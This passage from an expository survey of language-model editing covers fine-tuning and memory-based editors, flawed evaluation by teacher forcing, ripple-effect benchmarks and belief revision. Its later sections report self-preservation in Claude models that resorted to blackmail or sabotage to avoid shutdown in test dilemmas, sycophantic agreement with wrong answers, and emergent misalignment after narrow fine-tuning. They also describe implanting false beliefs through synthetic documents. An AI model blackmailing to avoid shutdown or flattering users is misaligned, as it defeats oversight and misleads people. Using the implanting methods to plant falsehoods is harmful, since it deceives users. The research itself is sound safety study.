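Earlier papers that dismissed fine-tuning after testing it depth-first on long sequences, or in the FT-L version, did not test it fairly. Their results show only that fine-tuning fails when run that way. The same is true of the fine-tuning results of Ren and colleagues, and their broad conclusion about changing weights needs to be tested against LocFT-BF.

The result doesn't affect comparisons on single edits, where there are no other edits to rotate through, so the drawdown that De Cao and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues measured for fine-tuning still stands. It also doesn't show that breadth-first fine-tuning beats sequential editors at sequential editing, because breadth-first fine-tuning trains on all 3,000 edits together, whereas AlphaEdit and RLEdit must apply early edits before the later ones arrive.

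Yang and colleagues answer that an operator can keep a list of past edits and fine-tune on the whole list whenever a new one comes in. At the 0.27 seconds per edit they measured on Llama-3-8B, a run over 3,000 edits takes about 14 minutes. Fine-tuning again after every new request, from the first to the 3,000th, would take about two weeks of computing in total. Doing so only once every 100 requests would cut this to about three and a half hours, but some errors would remain uncorrected for longer. If each run starts from the original weights, damage from one run cannot carry over into the next.

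### Leaving the weights alone

Memory-based editors never change the original network, so it doesn't accumulate damage. However, they must check whether each new input matches a stored edit.

SERAC uses the input's text to determine whether a stored edit applies. Its first network estimates, for each stored edit, the probability that the input lies in the edit's scope. If the highest estimate is above one half, a second network answers using both the question and that edit. *LOKI* (2026) describes DEFER, a version for long sequences of edits that trains both networks together as edits arrive. Training separate networks protects the original model, but those networks can still forget earlier edits.

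GRACE matches new inputs to stored edits inside the model. As *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (2025) describes it, GRACE adds a codebook of cached embeddings to a layer. Each entry has a key taken from the layer's activity on the edit example, a replacement value and a radius. If a new input falls within the radius of the nearest key, the layer returns the stored value; otherwise, it works as usual. When two edits with different answers lie close together, GRACE shrinks their radii to prevent overlap.

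GRACE's matching is very strict in practice. After the full zsRE sequence on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ren and colleagues found that 60.3% of its edits held, but the edited model answered only 2.7% of paraphrases correctly, compared with 2.4% for the unedited model. Every unrelated output stayed the same in their word-for-word check. GRACE therefore behaves much like the lookup table described at the start, with excellent locality and almost no generality.

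The best results in the study came from SCR, which stores each correction as text, retrieves the relevant ones and adds them to the prompt. Three of the study's authors had proposed SCR a year earlier. The table compares it with the best weight-changing method on the same model and edits. "Consequences" covers questions such as those that reverse the relation or use another name for the subject.

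| Method | Edits | Paraphrases | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.6% |
| GRACE | 60.3% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| SCR | 84.4% | 75.6% | 46.4% |

SCR's locality is lower than GRACE's. Only 46.0% of unrelated outputs stayed the same word for word, presumably because retrieved text can affect an answer even when it is irrelevant.

SCR also shifts computing time from editing to answering. Storing a correction takes almost no time, while AlphaEdit needs about 14 seconds for each edit. But with 1,000 stored facts, SCR takes 1.75 seconds per question, compared with 0.83 for the model edited with AlphaEdit. At those speeds, AlphaEdit takes less total time than SCR for 1,000 edits after about 15,000 questions. Going from 100 to 1,000 stored facts barely slowed SCR, but its success fell from 95.0% to 84.8%.

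Combining SCR with AlphaEdit did not help. When Ren and colleagues added SCR's retrieval to a model already edited with AlphaEdit, success was 81.9%, slightly below that of SCR alone, and the score on consequences fell from 46.4% to 26.8%.

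## Whether the usual tests detect a real correction

AlphaEdit's success rate on the same model and dataset varied greatly between papers. Different settings explain some of this range, but researchers also score edits differently, and the most common method is lenient.

### Teacher forcing

Many papers test an edit by *teacher forcing*. For each token in the correct answer, the test gives the model the question and the correct preceding tokens, even if the model got those wrong, and checks whether the model's most probable next token matches. The score is the share of tokens that match. Teacher forcing makes sense in training, but a user who asks a question doesn't supply the start of the correct answer.

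Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, use the example of an edit that changes Watts Humphrey's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Suppose the edit fails completely, and treat each word as one token:

| Text given to the model | Model's next word | Correct word |
|---|---|---|
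| Where does Watts Humphrey work? | Illinois | Massachusetts |
| The question, then "Massachusetts" | Institute | Institute |
| The question, then "Massachusetts Institute" | of | of |
| The question, then "Massachusetts Institute of" | Technology | Technology |

The failed edit scores 75%. Without prompting from the correct answer, the model would have written "Illinois Institute of Technology", which is wrong but also matches three words out of four. A fair test therefore has to let the model write its own answer and judge that answer as a whole.

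Real scores include a lot of this unearned credit. Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 questions from the zsRE locality set, and the model's own answers differed from the dataset's on 67% of them. It still scored 37.6% on those questions under teacher forcing.

### Scores when the model writes its own answer

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much published success rates depend on such help. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and tested each model only on questions it had got wrong before editing. In their stricter test, the model received task instructions with the question and wrote until it reached a normal stopping point, such as the end of a line. Another language model judged the answer. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model. The table gives the percentage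 of edits that succeeded.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat: usual test | Llama-2-7B-Chat: unaided | Llama-3-8B: usual test | Llama-3-8B: unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 61.1 | 100.0 | 56.0 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 | – | – |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 98.7 | 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 96.7 | 64.9 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 | 99.9 | 1.8 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 | 91.0 | 12.1 |

Every method scored above 90% on the usual test, including GRACE and WISE, which store edits in added memory modules and rarely gave the right answer unaided. Scores also dropped on the older datasets when the models answered unaided, but by less. On zsRE, for example, ROME's success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 99.6% to 82.0%.

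Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the test at a time, using 3,000 of the questions and Llama-3-8B.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, tokens matched | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Unaided, cut to the right answer's length, tokens matched | 100.0 | 96.7 | 92.9 | 99.6 | 76.5 |
| Unaided, cut to that length, judged as a whole | 100.0 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 99.2 | 70.0 |
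| Unaided, normal stopping point, judged as a whole | 20.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 30.1 | 4.6 |
| As in the row above, with task instructions | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

Teacher forcing is the smaller problem when the test repeats the wording of the edit. It matters more when task instructions precede the question. Removing teacher forcing then lowered ROME's score from 93.0% to 85.1% and GRACE's from 41.2% to 3.6%. The largest drop came when the test stopped cutting the output to the length of the right answer. One edited model, asked about the end of April Fools' Day, wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The target was "April 1st", so the shortened output would have passed. Another model correctly answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" but then kept repeating the name.

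The false addition is the more serious error because it spoils the answer. The repetition is a failure to stop, and software could trim it. The fourth row therefore probably understates how many facts the models had learned, while the rows above it overstate how many they could use.

Practice has changed slowly. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats unaided answers as a core measure, but Datta and colleagues still chose their layers by accuracy on the edit example, which they call the most important metric in knowledge editing.

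### Consequences that should follow

If Humphrey now works for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the model should place his employer in Cambridge, Massachusetts, instead of Chicago. Rephrasing the question about his employer doesn't test this, but two benchmarks from 2023 tested such consequences directly.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a set of test questions about facts within two steps of the edited fact in a database. The examples below follow an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The scores are average percentages for GPT-2 XL.

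| Kind of question | Example | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| A further fact about the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| A route to the edited subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| A fact that should stay | Who is Prince's mother? | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

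A question about the city of Humphrey's employer belongs in the second row. The methods did much better when a question just used another name for the subject, with at least 86.8% correct in every setting.

In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, the model gave its original answer in only 20.5%. It declined to answer in 45% and produced something wrong or irrelevant in the rest. When Cohen and colleagues left the weights alone and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact, the same model scored 29 points higher on average than with ROME. Evidently the model could draw many of these conclusions when the new fact was in its prompt, but it didn't draw them after ROME changed its weights.

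Newer editors have not closed the gap. In *SUIT*'s (2025) results for 100 edits about well-known subjects, AlphaEdit got 21.0% of the logical generalisations right and MEMIT 18.8%, and both scored zero on questions that refer to the edited subject indirectly. Rankings on this benchmark can mislead because it scores only edits that have already passed a direct check. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), 18 to 99 of the 100 edits passed, depending on the model and method, so the averages covered different sets of edits.

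The other 2023 benchmark, Zhong, Wu and colleagues' *MQuAKE*, tests edited models with questions that take two to four steps to answer. In one example, one edit makes James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E*, and another moves the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The question is which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters in, and the right answer changes from Emeryville, the home of Pixar, to Beijing. The table gives percentages for GPT-J.

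| Method | Edited facts recalled | Multi-step questions | Multi-step, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning with a weight limit | 46.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

The scoring was lenient, since a question counted as correct if the model answered any one of its three wordings correctly. But the unedited model's score is a fairer ceiling than 100%. Zhong and colleagues kept only questions for which GPT-J could recall each fact separately, yet before editing it answered just 40.5% of them correctly. Part of the failure is therefore GPT-J's weakness at combining facts, and the editing methods account for the drop from 40.5% to about 7%. Having the model write out its reasoning helped ROME most, perhaps because the model first writes the new name and can then retrieve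 the next fact about it as usual.

Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues tried to generate such questions automatically in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (June 2026). A program searches a database for regularities, and a language model turns them into questions. In their example, an edit changes the citizenship of the actress Valerie Hobson from the United Kingdom to Australia. Under the rule that spouses share a citizenship, her husband's citizenship should change too.

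One dataset has both direct and rule-based questions, and scores answers by their word overlap with the right answer, out of 100. Constrained fine-tuning of GPT-2 Large scored 24.6 on the direct questions and 0.5 on the rule-based ones. ROME on GPT-2 Medium also scored lower on the rule-based questions, with 8.7 compared to 16.4 on the direct ones. But Knowledge Neurons, a method that changes a few individual units, scored higher on the rule-based questions when used on GPT-2 XL, with 14.3 compared to 1.3.

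These numbers are weak evidence about the consequences of an edit. Scores this low on the edited facts themselves suggest that the edits or the scoring failed before any reasoning was involved. The published sample questions also appear to be about ordinary facts, such as Carl Sagan's occupation, and one of the rules behind them concerns two database entries that share a thumbnail picture. A model could answer these questions correctly by retaining what it learned before the edit, so they are closer to a test of locality.

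### Damage that the test questions miss

Tests of locality can miss rare damage because they sample only a small fraction of the possible questions. If an edit changes none of the answers to 2,000 random questions, the true rate of change could still be as high as 0.15% at 95% confidence, or 1,500 changed answers per million questions. The damage also tends to cluster near the edit, as it did with the Opel Astra, and few random questions fall there.

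The scoring can miss damage even on questions in the sample. For CounterFact, the usual locality test checks only whether the old answer has a higher probability than the new one. Suppose an edit changes one person's native language from French to English, and the model then wrongly calls Montesquieu a native speaker of Italian. The model still passes the test on Montesquieu if it gives French a higher probability than English.

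Liu and colleagues compared the usual scores with a direct check of whether editing changed the model's most probable next token after each unrelated question. They made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of ten methods. With MEMIT on CounterFact, the usual score fell only from 89.3% to 87.7%, but the top token changed on 23% of the questions. With RLEdit on zsRE, teacher-forced accuracy fell only from 38.6% to 36.7%, but the top token changed on 98.35% of the questions.

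A changed token can reflect a change in style rather than a lost fact, as when a model that used to begin "The answer is" now begins with the name. Some of the changes on zsRE were probably of this kind, since MEMIT raised the share of unrelated answers that matched the dataset's wording exactly from 0.2% to about 5%. The direct check therefore overstates the damage to knowledge, but it is far more consistent than the usual scores. It ranked the ten methods in nearly the same order on both datasets (a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 means identical order). For the usual scores the correlations were 0.28 and −0.09, so a method's locality on one dataset barely predicted its locality on the other.

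### Probing the space between questions

A February 2026 proposal tries to escape the fixed list of questions altogether. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, add random noise to the *embeddings*, the vectors that represent a prompt's tokens when they enter the model. Their benchmark, EVK-Bench, works as follows:

1. Take a prompt about an edited fact and look up its embeddings $E$.
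2. Add noise, $\tilde E = E + \Delta$, to the subject's tokens, the relation's tokens or all of them. Each entry of $\Delta$ comes from a bell curve with standard deviation 0.3.
3. Run the original and edited models on the same $\tilde E$, and take each model's internal vector at the last token.
4. Compute the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

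The average cosine is the benchmark's *embedding stability* score. *Text stability* is computed the same way, but on real prompts related to the edited facts, without noise. The table shows both scores, multiplied by 100, after 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, beside the ordinary CounterFact score on neighbouring facts.

| Method | Neighbouring facts | Embedding stability | Text stability |
|---|---|---|---|
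| Unedited model | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 45.2 | 52.1 | 50.6 |
| MEMIT | 70.1 | 83.7 | 71.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 77.2 | 83.3 | 74.0 |
| AlphaEdit with a penalty on noisy prompts | 80.0 | 84.4 | 74.7 |

Shuainan Liu and colleagues conclude that conventional benchmarks may overestimate how robust editors are, because AlphaEdit's edits succeed 98.6% of the time on CounterFact but its stability scores are much lower. The comparison doesn't support this conclusion, because the two figures measure different things on different scales. A stability score of 0.83 is a cosine and can't be read as an 83% success rate.

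Nobody has shown that this drift matters to users. A noisy embedding usually matches no text a user could type, and even text stability compares internal vectors, which can change without changing the model's answer. For example, if the output depended only on the first entry of a two-entry vector, a shift from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ would lower the cosine similarity to 0.71 but leave every output the same. The ranking is also puzzling, since MEMIT has slightly higher embedding stability than AlphaEdit but does seven points worse on real neighbouring facts.

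The last row of the table is the best evidence that the noisy prompts are relevant. Adding a KL penalty on changes to the model's outputs for noisy versions of the edit prompt raised the score on real neighbours by about three points, while the score on paraphrases fell from 91.8% to 90.4%. Such noise may therefore be more useful as a source of locality data than as a test.

### Edits with no complete answer key

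All these tests assume that someone knows which answers ought to change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody does. Model editing raises the problem of *belief revision*, which is how someone who learns a new fact should change their other beliefs. Philosophers have long studied this problem without agreeing on a solution.

One difficulty is that a new fact can fit several possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the world most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which world that is. Ordinary edits can be ambiguous too. An edit saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't determine the new address. An extreme edit, such as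 one saying that the moon is made of cheese, has more consequences than anyone could list, including changes to what the Apollo astronauts brought home.

The right conclusion also depends on what the model believed before. Suppose someone has inspected every object in the world but one, and every raven so far was black. If the last object is a green apple, they can be sure that all ravens are black. If billions of objects were still unseen, the same apple would be almost no evidence. Two reasoners can therefore draw different conclusions from the same fact without either making a mistake. Hase and colleagues know of no editing study that checks a model's background beliefs before marking its conclusions wrong.

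Many consequences of an edit are only probable. The edit and one other fact establish where Humphrey's new employer has its headquarters, but they only make it likely that he works in that city, since he might work at a branch or from home. The nationality of Valerie Hobson's husband is even less certain. If an edited model gives his nationality as Australian, a tester could count that as a success of generality or a failure of locality, depending on which facts the tester includes in the edit scope. Cohen and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

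The objection casts more doubt on passed tests than on failed ones. A model that names Andy Burnham as prime minister and also agrees that Keir Starmer holds the post has failed on any view of belief revision. But a model that passes every clear case may still be wrong, or neither right nor wrong, on the unclear ones. Hase and colleagues also question whether a language model has one set of beliefs to edit, since it may imitate different authors in different contexts. How firmly a model holds an implanted belief is a separate question.

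### Where the answer key can be complete

Hase and colleagues studied edits in an artificial world small enough to specify. They generated 204 million tokens of sentences about people and things with known properties, some of which make others likely, and trained a small language model with 83 million weights on these sentences. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences to calculate the exact probability that each fact should have after an edit.

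For a person's occupation, the calculation averages over the places where they might have studied:

$$p(\text{job}) = \sum_{\text{college}} p(\text{job} \mid \text{college})\; p(\text{college})$$

Suppose that 60% of college A's graduates are film producers, compared with 5% of college B's. If someone has a 95% chance of having attended A and a 5% chance of having attended B, the probability that they are a producer is about 57%. An edit that swaps those chances should lower it to about 8%, which is the correct probability even though the person's job remains uncertain.

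The edits, made by rank-one fine-tuning, always succeeded on the edited sentence and hardly changed answers about other people. But when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a related question about the same person, the edited model got that answer right only 1% of the time. Its average error in the probabilities of those answers grew from 0.34 to 0.59. The experiment tested only one editing method on one tiny model, which had not learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean even before the edit, so a larger model might do better. It does show that the failure to carry a correction through to related questions is real and not caused by vague test questions.

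Practical uses can be narrow in the same way. In the "iPod" edit to CLIP, a mug with a paper label is still a mug, so every test picture has a known right answer. In provable repair, the user's specification defines the correct output. In *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, Pinter and Elhadad (2023) doubt that anyone should edit facts directly and prefer approaches with better-defined objectives, such as concept erasure, which removes a named concept to prevent systematic bias.

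The operator of a question-answering service about the British government could do something similar for the Burnham edit. A table of offices and their holders gives the right answer to every question drawn from it, such as "Who is the deputy prime minister?", both before and after one entry changes. The operator could have the model write each answer unaided and check it in full against the table. The table would not cover other questions people asked.

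## Correcting conduct rather than facts

A table of offices and their holders can be used to check whether a model names the right prime minister, but it doesn't specify how the model should behave when a user insists that Keir Starmer still has the job. Suppose the model in the operator's service gives in and agrees. It may well answer "Andy Burnham" when nobody argues, so the fault is its tendency to agree with users who are wrong, which correcting more facts won't fix.

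For a factual edit, the operator writes one question and one answer. A good reply to a mistaken user can take many forms, and a model trained on only one of them may learn the wording instead of the conduct. An edit to conduct also has no obvious key. ROME takes its key from the last token of the subject's name, but a user's mistake may concern a minister, a date or a drug dose, and the model may have to compare two messages to notice it. The edit scope covers every conversation in which the user gets something wrong. It excludes conversations in which the user is right, often in almost the same words, and the model should keep agreeing in those.

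### Narrow training, broad misconduct

Fine-tuning can change a model's conduct far beyond what the training data cover. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not tell the user about them. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In model-editing terms, this effect, called emergent misalignment, is an extreme failure of locality.

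Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested ways to prevent emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 examples of each. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions in three formats, and another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. Answers that scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence counted as misaligned.

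One defence penalised the KL divergence between the model being trained and the original model on the training examples. Another added an "evil" direction to the model's internal vectors during training, so that training would encode less of it in the weights. The simplest mixed in 5% ordinary instruction data. Kaczér and colleagues chose these examples either at random or by a score that was high when misaligned models had a much larger loss on an answer than the aligned model did. They dropped refusals from the selected examples because the refusals made the model less coherent.

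The table averages their results over the four datasets, as percentages of answers.

| Training | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, trained domain | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| "Evil" direction | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Ordinary data, random | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Ordinary data, selected | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

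A high figure in the middle column is good because the bad advice stands in for any narrow behaviour a customer might want to train. The KL penalty removed more than nine tenths of the general misalignment, but it also removed nearly half of the trained behaviour. A penalty measured on the training data can't separate that behaviour from its side effects. The selected data prevented slightly more of the general misalignment without weakening the trained behaviour, but the answers were less coherent than with the penalty.

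The KL penalty did the most harm on a benign task that contradicted what the model already knew, which was simplifying algebra with the meanings of the operator signs swapped. Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy to 30–38% on the three versions of this task. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training. None of the other defences caused this failure.

The KL penalty did less harm on less artificial tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7% without the penalty and 87.7% with it. With the "evil" direction, accuracy after the same training was only 66.0% or 38.3%, depending on the direction's strength. Kaczér and colleagues consider it an open question how often a KL penalty would keep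 a model from learning real tasks.

### A penalty on other data

A penalty measured on separate data does not directly conflict with what the model is being trained to learn. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice while penalising KL divergence on about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wanted the model to learn the bad advice but behave well everywhere else.

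Simply adding the 300 examples to the training data did not preserve general conduct. Giving them more weight did, but the model then learned less of the medical lesson. Of the seven methods Azarbal and colleagues compared, the two with the best trade-offs were the KL penalty and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They note that separate work on the same medical data also found a KL penalty more effective than mixing in extra examples.

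Azarbal and colleagues also produced the same fault as in the operator's model, using harmless data. They trained Gemma-2B on greatest common divisors, partly through dialogues in which a user proposes an answer and the model confirms it. Every proposed answer was correct, yet the trained model became more likely to confirm wrong ones. The effect extended to other mathematics and, more weakly, to capital cities and medical advice. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly when asked plainly, so it was not confirming wrong answers out of ignorance.

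As protection, they used examples in which the model rejects wrong claims about capitals. A KL penalty on these examples showed promise, although results varied widely between training runs. They needed examples about divisors to reduce the false confirmations about divisors. When correcting conduct, it is hard to know in advance which locality data the penalty will need.

Azarbal and colleagues got a similar result in a toy task. The model learned a rule that assigned a colour to each combination of a point and a trigger word, and the trigger words fell into seven categories. When they then reversed the colours for words of positive emotion only, accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding 20 examples with one word from another category restored the right colours for that word, but usually not for other words in its category.

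Soligo and colleagues (2026), whose work Kaczér and colleagues summarise, offer an explanation for why misalignment spreads. They found that general misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights than misalignment in one domain, and is more stable. If so, a parameter-space constraint would favour the broad change over the narrow one. A KL penalty can suppress the broad change, but the misalignment spreads after a little further training without the penalty.

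Other attempts to avoid the spread have had less success. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule and found no strong runs with better general alignment at a similar or lower training loss. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how stable the effect is. In its experiments, a few aligned examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but a difference in response length explained most of this recovery. Once the lengths matched, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. Apparent corrections of conduct can therefore depend on features of the data unrelated to conduct.

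### Removing a direction from the weights

Direct rewriting needs a direction to act on, and toxic language appears to have one. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, introduced a method called ProFS, which edits each layer from the middle of the model upwards:

1. Run the model on pairs of sentences, one toxic and one not, and subtract the non-toxic sentence's internal vector from the toxic one's.
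2. Remove the part of each difference that lies along the average non-toxic vector, which mostly represents common words and punctuation.
3. Find the main directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ in which the remaining differences vary.
4. Remove these directions from the feed-forward output matrix:

$$W' = \Big(I - \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_iv_i^\top\Big)W$$

Suppose there is one toxic direction, $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the layer would have returned $(2, 1)$ for some token. The part of this output along the toxic direction has length 2, so removing it leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$.

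When ProFS removes a single direction $v$, it changes the matrix by $-v\,(W^\top v)^\top$, which is a rank-one update like ROME's. ProFS starts from an unwanted output, whereas ROME starts from a chosen key. The ProFS edit therefore affects every input for which the layer would have produced that output, without anyone having to list the situations in which the model might be toxic.

In GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, the top two directions corresponded to swear words and insults, and the next two to topics such as politics. Uppaal and colleagues removed only the top two. The table gives the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text and an automatic toxicity score for its continuations of provocative prompts.

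| Method | Sentence pairs | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 48.0% | 29.7 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 36.4% | 29.9 |
| ProFS | 500 | 26.8% | 32.5 |
| ProFS without step 2 | 500 | 9.9% | 94.9 |

ProFS used a quarter as much data as DPO and reduced toxicity more, but it also raised perplexity more. Removing the average direction along with the toxic ones (last row) gave the lowest toxicity score, but the model then wrote nonsense.

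ProFS also tolerates labelling errors. Swapping the labels in a pair changes the difference $t$ to $-t$, but $(-t)(-t)^\top = tt^\top$, so the main directions stay the same. Toxicity hardly changed even with half the labels swapped. DPO is more vulnerable because its gradient averages over the pairs, so a wrong label partly cancels the effect of the correct ones.

The method may extend beyond toxicity. Uppaal and colleagues edited Mistral-7B using 500 examples of general preferences and had another model compare its answers with the original's. The edited model won 78.2% of the comparisons, compared with 74.1% for DPO. The toxicity edit slightly lowered the Mistral model's average score on seven general tests, from 64.2 to 63.6, while DPO raised it to 65.3.

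Toxic language is easier to remove because it has its own vocabulary. The operator's model probably uses the same polite words to agree with users whether they are mistaken or right. A direction for agreement might be easy to find, but removing it would damage both kinds of reply.

### Editors trained on a requirement

A learned editor can work from a measure of conduct instead of an edit example. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2025), in *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators*, trained a hypernetwork that takes the weights of another network and returns edited weights in a single pass. It learns from a collection of trained networks by minimising

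$$d(f_\theta, f_{\theta'}) + \lambda\, r(\theta')$$

Here $d$ is the average change in the outputs on ordinary data, and $r$ measures how far the edited network falls short of the requirement. The method computes $d$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded variant of KL divergence.

To reduce bias, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues define $r$ as the largest gap between demographic groups in true-positive or false-positive rates. Suppose a network approves loans for 80% of the men who would repay and 65% of the women who would. Among people who would not repay, it approves 10% of the men and 12% of the women. The true-positive rates differ by 15 percentage points and the false-positive rates by 2, so $r$ is 0.15.

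The same framework covers data minimisation, the principle in data protection law that a system should use only the data it needs. Here, $r$ is the number of input features the network still uses. Training replaces the choice between using and ignoring a feature with a number between 0 and 1, as with the learned masks for vision transformers. For bias, it replaces hard classifications with probabilities.

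Kalogeropoulos and colleagues report better trade-offs than they got from retraining or from common methods of adjusting a trained network, but their experiments cover small feed-forward networks, not language models. The approach also needs a computable requirement. The operator could use the rate at which the model agrees with false claims, but would still have to decide which claims to include.

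### How deeply a model holds an edited belief

Some conduct depends on what a model believes, so changing the belief may change the conduct. This works only if the model uses the new belief outside the questions that usually test an edit. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this by implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Some were plausible, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others contradicted basic science, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

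For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, then compared three ways of implanting it:

- *Prompting* put the false fact in the system prompt. They wrote 20 versions and used the most convincing one.
- *AlphaEdit* changed the weights directly, after they had split the description into single-sentence facts.
- *Synthetic document fine-tuning* trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the fact for granted. The training data also included 40,000 ordinary web pages.

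Slocum and colleagues call the property they measured *belief depth*. One group of tests checked whether the model used the false fact in related tasks. If it had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for example, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

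They also challenged the belief. In one test, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. In others, it had to find errors in a text based on the implanted fact, or defend its answer over four turns against a second model that pointed out contradictions.

Finally, they examined the model's internal vectors with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to distinguish vectors for true statements from those for false ones. If the model deeply believes the implanted statement, the probe should classify that statement as true and the original fact as false.

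AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest. It is designed to edit short statements, so this comparison tests it beyond its intended use, but an operator who wants to change conduct faces the same difficulty. Prompted models used the false fact in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged.

Models trained on documents usually passed all three groups of tests, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. In tests on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning, up to 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference to whether the model rejected the false beliefs.

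A stricter probe, trained partly on implanted facts in a smaller model, could still pick out most of the falsehoods, but it failed on all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves the falsehoods, because the probe may be detecting quirks of generated documents, such as more words expressing surprise.

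The variety of the documents was important to the method's success, and training on paraphrases of the description generalised less well. But the variety also made the model mention the implanted fact too often in answers to unrelated questions, unless the training data included ordinary web pages and each generated document began with a special tag. The study covers factual beliefs, not values. Anyone who can change a model's weights can also use such methods to implant falsehoods or remove safeguards.

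### Corrections that fit only the test

Anthropic has applied similar training to conduct. Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. In a typical case, the model could avoid being shut down by threatening an engineer. To correct this fault, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, generated many similar dilemmas and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the AI behaved well. The table gives the average rate of misconduct on three tests.

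| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Training on responses that showed the right action made little difference unless the responses also explained why it was right. To get such explanations, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions about ethics when generating the responses, then removed the instructions before training.

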